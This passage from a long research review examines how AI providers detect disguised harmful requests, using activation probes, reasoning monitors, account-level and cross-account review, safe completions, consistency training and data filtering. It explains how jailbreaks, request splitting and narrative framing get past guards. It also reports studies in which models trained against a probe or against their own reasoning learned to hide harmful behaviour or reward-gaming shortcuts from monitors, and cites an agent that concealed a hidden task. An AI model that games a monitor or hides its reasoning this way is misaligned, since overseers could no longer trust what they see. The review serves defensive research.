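The tests also covered only fairly simple readers at two points in the prompt. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that combines signals from many layers, and reports that it outperformed open guard models and generalised better to benchmarks outside its training data. More complex readers might therefore find a judgement that Mishra and colleagues missed. Showing this would require repeating the comparison with refusals at an equal false-positive rate.

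### New collections and new attacks

A probe trained on one collection of requests can fail badly on another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one collection of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were right on more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same collections, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

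Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests malicious. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests from two of the collections, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had relied heavily on sentence structure, but they had learned from a narrow set of examples, so the result does not show that every probe would fail this way.

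*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) studies transfer between types of attack. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts to produce 10,800 attempts, then trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

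Kirch and colleagues then left one attack type at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on that type. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for the one model without safety training did better on the attack types left out. They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features.

These probes predicted whether the model would comply, so they measured something close to what the model planned to do. Their poor transfer is a serious problem for monitors meant to detect successful jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence against probes meant to detect harm in the request, since harmful requests could produce similar activations even when the jailbreaks work differently.

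### Probes around Gemini

The strongest evidence for probes comes from the cyberattack monitors that Google DeepMind has deployed around Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe's performance depended heavily on its design and the variety of its training data. Because the simplest probe averages over every token, a harmful sentence in a prompt of nearly a million tokens barely changes its score. Their preferred probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest result. The table compares both probes with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts.

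| Test | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks written into a narrative missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
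| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The preferred probe was trained without known jailbreaks or very long prompts, yet it missed fewer attacks of each kind than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. So probes don't always transfer poorly to kinds of attack they weren't trained on.

The narrative prompts are the closest match to Karne's softened requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each attack naturally into a story, and an automatic rater checked that the resulting answers were harmful. The preferred probe missed 42% of these prompts, about 18 times its miss rate on known jailbreaks. Like the text filters that recognise jailbreak templates, it did much better against familiar attacks than against requests built into innocent-looking text.

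Another probe missed only 4% of the narrative prompts, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The preferred probe's misses are therefore partly due to a strict limit on false alarms. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

If the probe passes only uncertain cases to a language model, a softened request with a very low score never gets that second check, even if the language model would catch it. Better training examples could raise those scores, since the training data did not include the narrative prompts either. But the study's methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

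Probes may have a more lasting advantage against encoded requests. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defend against these attacks better than language models do. This is probably because the model has to decode the request to answer it, so its activations can reveal a meaning that a separate text guard cannot read.

### Training a model against its own monitor

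If probes can detect harm, a developer might use them to train the model as well as to monitor it. But this training could teach the model to evade the probes instead of making it safer, so that they miss its harmful answers.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on a Llama model whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral model with no training to refuse. At each step, the model wrote answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe gave every token of those answers a score z, with positive scores indicating harm. The training then reduced the average of

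max(0, 1 + z),

which reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A separate penalty discouraged changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks.

When the researchers kept the same probe throughout, this measure fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Their activations had moved to the side that the probe labelled harmless, while their behaviour had changed much less. A provider relying on that probe would have seen an apparent success.

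Updating the probe after every training step made the models substantially less harmful and largely preserved their other abilities. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. Instead, they often changed the subject, gave unusable instructions or produced broken text. One model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about cooking.

The harm also remained detectable. New linear probes trained on the finished models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. In a separate experiment on dishonesty, training against updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and new probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly.

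The AUROCs for harm are too low to be reassuring at the false-positive rates that live monitors use. The new probes' training and test examples also came from the same collection, so these figures don't show that the probes would recognise disguised requests. An attacker with enough access to a model can target its activations directly and evade the monitors that read them.

The experiment supports using a new probe for monitoring after training a model against an earlier one. The model may have learned to produce low scores on the earlier probe, which the provider would then take as evidence of safety.

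## Whether monitoring reasoning and whole accounts catches disguised requests

Text guards usually judge one request at a time, and so do most of the activation probes described above. Reasoning monitors check the model's reasoning, and account-level review covers many requests from the same account, so either could catch a request whose wording looks harmless. But when a disguise works on the model, the model's reasoning will often look harmless too. Reviewing requests together exposes split tasks, but it also produces many false alarms.

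### Whose intent the reasoning shows

When a model has an aim that its developer would not want, such as cheating on a coding task, it may write that aim down while it plans. But if a user successfully hides a harmful purpose from the model, the model never infers that purpose, so a monitor can't find it in the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's own behaviour from what the model writes. Some plant a hint in a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated. The evaluations cover misbehaviour such as bias, flattery and lying, but none covers a model helping a user who has disguised a harmful request.

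As with GPT-5.4, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than those that couldn't. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the post, Guan, Wang and colleagues score monitors with a new measure, g-mean², which multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cases scores 0.89 with a 1% false-positive rate and 0.81 with a 10% rate. Because many more false positives lower the score only slightly, a good score doesn't show that a monitor could work on live traffic.

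Some of this carries over to disguised requests. A model that decodes an encoded request may write it out in plain words in its reasoning, and a model that doubts a cover story may note the doubt and then help anyway. A reasoning monitor could flag both. However, a model with strong refusal training will often refuse once it notices a harmful purpose, so the requests it still answers will tend to be those where it didn't notice one. Because of this same filtering, a reasoning monitor's recall on answered requests should fall as refusals improve. OpenAI's evaluations don't test that prediction.

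Follow-up questions might recover some of what the first reasoning leaves out. When OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything "sketchy", monitors performed better, mostly because of the models' new reasoning rather than their answers. A provider could similarly ask a model what else its answer might be used for. In CeSIA's benchmark, general-purpose models often labelled a prompt harmful but answered it anyway, so a separate question could reveal a judgement that had no effect on the reply.

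An attacker could also tell the model to keep its reasoning free of anything suspicious. Separate work by OpenAI found that current models struggle to control their reasoning even when they know someone is monitoring it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this than other models. For most models, an attacker would therefore probably find it easier to hide a request's purpose from the model than to get the model to hide it from the monitor.

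All of this depends on models continuing to write readable reasoning. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their reasoning.

### When training acted on the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng, estimates what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, for shortcuts, or ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly.

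During training, the model came to use terms related to shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning. But features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour was getting worse. A monitor that reads the reasoning could still have found evidence of nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end.

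In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop, although the evidence is one pair of runs. Earlier work by OpenAI also found that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave.

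Refusal training may affect attackers in a similar way. It penalises openly stating a harmful aim, so a refused user can try again without mentioning the aim. But a training algorithm adjusts the model after every batch of attempts, and the model can't leave, whereas a person may see only a few refusals before giving up or trying another service. The training in Google's run also acted directly on the text that a reasoning monitor reads. An attacker can learn something from a refusal about the wording of the request, but usually can't learn what the model wrote in its reasoning or whether a monitor flagged it. Google's result therefore shows that penalising a visible sign of a behaviour can hide the behaviour, but it can't show how many refused users would disguise their requests.

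The result also suggests that developers could weaken the reasoning monitor through refusal training, even without an attacker. If the training penalised a model for mentioning a harmful interpretation in its reasoning, the model might stop mentioning such interpretations while still answering some of the requests.

### Why one request may not be enough

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define request splitting strictly: no single piece achieves the harmful goal. A monitor that reads one request gives the same verdict on the same words, whoever sends them. Let F be the set of requests that it flags. Then

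recall = P(request is in F | attacker)
false-positive rate = P(request is in F | ordinary user).

If the pieces attackers send are requests that ordinary users send just as often, the two rates are equal whatever F contains, so the monitor can do no better than chance. Better training or a larger model can't change that, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell an attacker from an ordinary user.

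Real pieces are rarely that ordinary, but they can come close. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people could ask the fireworks question for innocent reasons.

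Several weak signs can add up. Let r be how many times more common a request is among attackers than among ordinary users. If a user's requests are independent of one another, then

odds of an attacker = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker and that each of 12 requests is 1.5 times as common among attackers. One such request is almost no evidence that a user is an attacker. All 12 together multiply the odds by about 130, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 11%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but if a provider blocked every user who made all 12 requests, nearly nine in ten of those blocked would be innocent.

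### How well splitting works on stricter models

Brown and colleagues compared splitting with jailbreaks on 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused, that weak open models usually got wrong and that several strong models answered the same way. In the splitting attack, a weak model divided the question, a strong model answered the pieces, and the weak model combined the answers. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. Its splitting results are for an improved version of the attack, in which the researchers trained the weak model on harmless examples.

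| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

On the two models that answered most readily, jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting requests. On GPT-5, which refused nearly everything, splitting worked almost three times as often as the best jailbreak. The two Claude models don't fit the pattern, because splitting did no better on them than jailbreaks. Guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, and with 50 questions the small differences could easily be due to chance.

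Splitting was also harder to detect than jailbreaking. Brown and colleagues split or jailbroke the refused questions and a set of similar questions that leading models answer freely, then used Llama Guard 3 to distinguish the two sets. Its AUROC was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for split pieces. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. In a small Llama model, activations for split pieces mostly resembled those for the freely answered questions, whereas activations for jailbreaks resembled those for the refused questions.

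The GPT-5 result and the detection scores are among the clearest signs that strong refusals can leave attackers with methods that monitors also miss. The method that worked best on the strictest model was also the one the text guard was worst at recognising. These results are weaker evidence that attackers adapt to refusals, because the researchers chose the attacks and no refused user had to discover them. Refusals still limited the damage, since GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces.

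### Reading a user's requests together

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful requests. A monitor that reads only a user's most recent requests fails if the attacker sends enough harmless requests between the pieces of a harmful task, because the monitor no longer reads the earlier pieces. The researchers therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model read them together whenever a new request arrived.

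They tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. So more context helped mainly when the monitor could reason about it.

As attackers mixed in more harmless requests, false positives rose significantly for every classifier tested. This may be partly because the method looks at each person's 30 most suspicious requests, which will look worse the more requests that person has sent. A biologist with a long history could therefore look more like an attacker than a newcomer would.

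### Conversations with agents

Monitors can also read an agent's actions, and an agent that carries out a split task has to take the harmful actions itself. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 records of such work, including 582 split tasks with harmful goals. In one, an agent drafts a phishing email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back and emails stolen data to the attacker. A language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools.

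They also measured timing. Their "harm window" runs from E, the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, to X, the action that achieves the goal. If a monitor first raises a flag at message t, it is on time when

E ≤ t ≤ X.

In the phishing example, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68. The table shows results for monitors built on Gemma 4, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each column.

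| What the monitor read | What it judged | Split tasks flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall purpose | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | The agent's action | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that read a single message still caught 78% of the split tasks. It read the agent's messages rather than the user's requests, so this result is consistent with the limit on one-request classifiers. Sending a phishing email looks harmful whatever request led to it. In many of the records, the agent had also done something clearly harmful well before the request that completed the plan, so those tasks were not split into entirely harmless parts.

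Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues count those as failures, but a provider that mainly wants to prevent harm may not mind them. In the 21 early flags the researchers examined, the monitors had often reacted to preparation for the harmful act, and only one flag came when the conversation contained nothing harmful. Early flags are a bigger problem if a person has to review the case, because the reviewer has less evidence.

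The results are probably optimistic. A 10% false-positive rate is far too high for blocking live traffic, and setting the thresholds on separate data lowered the Gemma monitors' share of on-time flags by about 12 percentage points on average. The agents in these records also carry out harmful tasks without objecting, whereas a model with good refusal training would stop some of those tasks.

Pramod and colleagues also tested that case, using copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the models used to judge its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. The researchers count these as false positives because no harm followed. That is right for a monitor that blocks answers, since there was nothing left to block, but for account-level review a refused attempt is useful evidence about what the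 user wants.

Giving a monitor more history is not always enough to catch a disguised request. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) on an agent that spread a hidden task across many changes to a codebase. Monitors that simply read more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. The agent was hiding its own aim, but a provider has much the same problem when looking for a user who spreads a disguised request over time.

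### Linking separate accounts

An attacker who opens several accounts can spread the pieces of a task so that no one user's history contains them all. The group behind the espionage campaign split its work across separate sessions in this way, and Anthropic pieced the evidence together afterwards. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack that spreads one hacking task across accounts. A standard monitor caught only about 20% of these tasks, though it caught nearly all tasks of the same kind when the attacker split them within one conversation.

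Their defence looks for similar requests across all users while the traffic is still coming in. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score s. The system then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers and compares it with the averages of existing groups of similar requests. It adds the request to the closest group or starts a new one. Comparing a request with a few group averages is much cheaper than comparing it with every earlier conversation. A language model reviews the group if the new request looks very suspicious, or if the k highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold:

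s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > threshold.

Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations, most of them between users and coding agents, and compared this system with the standard monitor.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
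|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85% | 4.3% |

Linking accounts halved the false alarms at the same recall and caught attacks about 30% earlier. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. However, an attack counted as caught once the system refused any one of its harmful requests. An attacker who lost one account at that point might be able to finish the task with another.

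False alarms are still the main obstacle. With 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. That rate is roughly 30 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system flagged. Harmful conversations are probably also much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitoring system's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A provider could instead use it to choose accounts for human review, where a false alarm takes up an investigator's time but doesn't interrupt a user.

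Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that superficial changes could spread an attack's pieces across neighbouring groups and delay a review, so the researchers made the system check several related groups at once. The system caught 82% of sessions in which the attackers fed it misleading text, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

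Unexpectedly, the system in the exercise also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions, because attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompt, even under new user names. Finding a working disguise by trial and error therefore has a weakness, since a monitor that stores the failed versions can recognise the next one. Storing past attempts gives no such advantage against a person whose first attempt is already well disguised.

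### What a provider cannot see

The per-user defence in the 2025 benchmark assumes that each person keeps one account. Grouping similar requests relaxes that assumption, but only within one provider. If an attacker sends half the pieces to another provider, each provider holds half the evidence. Even if one provider receives every piece, the attacker can combine the answers on a private computer, as the weak model did in the splitting experiment. The provider then never receives the finished plan and has to infer it from the questions.

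Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. The platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of researchers, so a monitor that treated its traffic as one user's history could mistake unrelated projects for a single plan, or miss one dangerous project among many ordinary ones.

Companies already act on accounts as well as single requests. Google lists account enforcement after launch among its safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon. But to link requests, a company must keep records of them and, if it looks across accounts, compare people's conversations with those of strangers. Pramod and colleagues call monitoring a form of surveillance and warn that their scores do not show that the monitors are ready to control real traffic. Deleting records sooner would protect users' privacy, but it would also let an attacker wait until the earlier requests were deleted. Keeping only the most suspicious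 requests, as both of the systems above do, reduces the amount stored. But an innocent user's most suspicious requests may also be their most sensitive, such as a worried parent's questions about poisons or a novelist's questions about explosives.

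## Defences that do not depend on how a request is worded

If a model refuses mainly because of how a request is worded, an attacker gains by rewording it. Retraining guards on reworded requests reduces that gain, but developers can also use defences that don't depend on wording. They can train a model to limit what its answers contain or to treat a disguised request like the plain one, or they can keep it from learning the dangerous material at all. They can also hide from users which attempts a monitor has flagged, or check who the users are. Each of these defences still leaves attackers with other methods worth trying.

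### Judging the answer

OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. The reinforcement learning for o3 had rewarded the model for refusing or complying correctly. Under safe completions, one grader scores how safe a reply is (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1, and

reward = h × s.

A detailed harmful answer earns no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal is safe but earns little because it doesn't help. The best-rewarded reply to an ambiguous request therefore gives as much help as the policy allows, such as general information without working details. GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the engineering-style prompt that o3 had fully answered, and pointed to published standards and licensed professionals.

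Disguising a request helps less against such a model, because the user may get past the refusal and still not get the details. Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The fairest comparison is between two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model replied safely more often than the refusal-trained model when the user's intent was unclear, and about as often when it was openly malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, though the extra failures were probably minor. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its replies to a sample of prompts about illicit behaviour as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

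The failures also became less severe. Among unsafe replies to biology prompts, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so this improvement can't all be attributed to safe completions. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on biology, but the one trained on safe completions was more helpful.

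Wording still matters to some extent. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else, so hiding that intent still helps an attacker a little. The graders read the prompt as well as the reply, so a well-disguised request could mislead them during training.

The main objection to safe completions is that the graders score one reply at a time. A user who asks for many pieces may receive only permissible replies and still assemble something harmful from them. Safe completions therefore give attackers a reason to split their requests, and split requests are also hard to detect with text guards. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how well the method works against someone who keeps pressing for the missing details.

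### Training on the plain and disguised versions together

Consistency training goes directly at the gap between two wordings of one request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The "teacher" stays fixed and reads the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The "student" reads the same request inside a jailbreak and writes a reply. For each token of that reply, the method computes

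gap = log P(token | student, disguised request) − log P(token | teacher, plain request).

Training lowers the average gap between the log probabilities that the student and the teacher give each token. If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 0.1%, the gap is about 6.2, so the student learns to avoid replies that the teacher would hardly ever write. An older form of consistency training uses refusals that the teacher wrote in advance, which the student learns to copy, instead of the student's own replies.

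Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on other requests. The fixed attack used one role-play or scenario prompt per request. For the adaptive attack, they trained a separate language model against each defended model. This attacker saw the target's replies and their scores, and had up to 40 attempts at each request. The last three columns measure general ability.

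| Model and added training | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Hard science questions right | Mathematics problems right | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32% | 95% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B, copied refusals | 0% | 17% | 39% | 88% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, own replies | 0% | 0% | 43% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 38% | 100% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
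| Qwen3-8B, copied refusals | 4% | 12% | 17% | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, own replies | 0% | 1% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36% | 94% | 63% | 91% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b, copied refusals | 0% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b, own replies | 1% | 0% | 58% | 88% | 62% |

Training on the model's own replies stopped almost every attack. gpt-oss-20b's scores in science and mathematics fell only slightly, but Qwen3-8B lost about 20 percentage points in both. Training gpt-oss-20b on copied refusals stopped every attack, but this means very little because the model had become nearly useless.

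The adaptive test may also have been easier to pass than it looks. The attacker learned from a score that is zero for every refusal, so against a model that refuses everything, the attacker has nothing to learn from.

In Han and colleagues' experiment, certainly fewer requests got past the models trained on their own replies. The adaptive attack succeeded against these models on one of 249 combinations of model and request. One success can't show whether the requests that still get through are harder for monitors to detect, and the experiment did not include a monitor.

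The worked example from the start suggests that the number of requests the model answers matters more than the share of them the monitor misses. In that example, uneven hardening left the model answering 45% of indirect requests, and leaks rose to 270 once everyone who had asked bluntly reworded their requests. If consistency training cut that 45% to 5%, the model would answer 50 of the 1,000 requests, and a monitor that missed 60% of them would leave 30 leaks. Even if those 50 were so well disguised that the monitor missed them all, there would be fewer leaks than the 135 from the weakly refusing model.

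The effect of consistency training depends on whether it covers the disguises that attackers use. All the attacks in the study were role-play or scenario prompts, so it can't show how the models would handle encoded or merely softened requests. The method also needs a plainly worded version of the request that the teacher model refuses. A task split into pieces has no such version, because each piece is harmless by itself, so consistency training also makes splitting relatively more attractive to attackers.

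The main objection is that the text added to a request should sometimes change the answer. A model trained to ignore everything around a request to break into a server would also ignore a true statement that the user owns the server. And because every jailbreak pair contains a harmful request, the model could learn to refuse any request framed as fiction, much as Karne's guard learned to flag indirect wording when its training data contained no harmless examples of it. Tests of science and mathematics wouldn't reveal this.

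### Removing the knowledge

Disguising a request doesn't help an attacker if the model can't supply what they want. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this by filtering the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of documents. A filter flagged documents containing two or more biological terms associated with dangerous research, about 8% of the total. A small classifier then judged what those documents were about. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

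One study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them on questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo refusals and other safeguards added after pretraining, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much computation for a determined attacker, but they expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. This durability matters most for open-weight models, so filtering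 is one of the few defences that still works after displacement.

Later studies suggest that developers could go further. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested removing individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. This did less damage to other abilities, and filtering became more effective as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the lost knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

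Results on the real target have been more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by about a third.

The main objection is that an attacker can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this. However, no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone who can find the passage may not need the model much. That argument is less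 convincing if the hard part is combining many passages or working out why an experiment failed.

If the model is monitored, though, filtering may push attackers towards more conspicuous prompts, the opposite of what surface-level refusal does. A text guard has little to recognise in a mildly worded question, but a lot in a page of technical text about a pathogen. None of these studies tested this, and the effect would disappear if the model fetched the text with a search tool whose results the monitor didn't read.

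Filtering also suits only some kinds of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. A phishing email needs no rare facts, and the skills used to attack software overlap heavily with those used to write and repair it. Even for rare facts, a developer has to find the relevant documents, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes are difficult to label accurately at scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the harder problem of whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that the filter let through.

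### Refusing openly or detecting silently

An attacker can learn from a visible refusal. The adaptive attacker in the consistency study received its failed prompts and the target's replies, and was told to work out what had triggered the refusals. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests to the models with no added training, while the fixed prompts succeeded on 32% to 38%. Feedback explains only part of that gap, because the adaptive attacker also had many more attempts.

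A provider could withhold some of this information from attackers by having a monitor record suspicious requests without blocking them, and acting on the account later. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of disguised requests. If it blocks them openly, an attacker who keeps trying new wordings needs five attempts on average to get past it, and learns which wording worked. If it only records them and someone reviews the account after ten requests, the chance that the monitor missed all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, provided the misses are independent. Often they won't be. If the attacker reuses one disguise that either always or never fools the monitor, the chance that it misses all ten is 20%.

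The main objection to silent detection is that the attacker may already have ten harmful answers by the time of the review. How much this matters depends on the harm. Game companies often ban cheaters in delayed batches, so that the makers of cheating software can't easily tell how it was detected. The delay spoils a few more matches, which is acceptable. Delay is harder to accept for weapon instructions, because banning the account doesn't take them back. A scam operation that needs thousands of messages falls in between, since stopping it after a day still prevents most of the harm.

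Earlier cases suggest that secrecy helps but has limits. Attacks on the prompt-injection defence MELON worked less often when the attacker knew nothing about it, but most still succeeded. The unchanged jailbreak detector, which no attacker could respond to, lost little recall over nine months. Neither case included a comparison of open blocking and delayed action against the same attackers, which would show how much the delay helps.

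Silent detection makes it harder for attackers to tune their requests against the monitor, but they can still see the model's refusals and tune against those. Karne found that requests which get past the model are already harder for monitors to catch, and silent detection would not change that.

A provider could also try to hide refusals by returning a weaker or deliberately useless answer. Skilled users may notice and switch models, as Zhipu's employees did. But an honest user whom the monitor flagged by mistake might rely on the bad answer without noticing. With an open refusal, that person would at least know to look elsewhere.

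Providers can block the most dangerous answers immediately without revealing the other signals that led them to investigate an account. The attacker then learns that one request failed, but not how much the provider has noticed.

### Checking who is asking

Some requests are harmful or harmless depending only on who sends them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the owner of the software or from someone planning to attack it. Verifying users adds information that the wording doesn't contain.

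Suppose 1,000 honest security testers and 50 attackers send the same kinds of request. If the provider blocks them all, 20 of every 21 people blocked are innocent. If 900 of the testers verify themselves and no attacker does, the provider can serve those 900 and block the remaining 150, of whom a third are attackers. Strict refusals then block 100 innocent people instead of 1,000, even though the monitor hasn't improved. But if five attackers also get verified, they receive more help than they would have under a single rule for everyone.

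OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 for users of GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it introduced a more permissive model for vetted users and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains, and a small group of testers received fuller access first. GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, went to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, a programme for offensive testing. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes stricter identity and account checks and more monitoring for this model.

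Anthropic divided its own scheme into three tiers in October. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Examples of what the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
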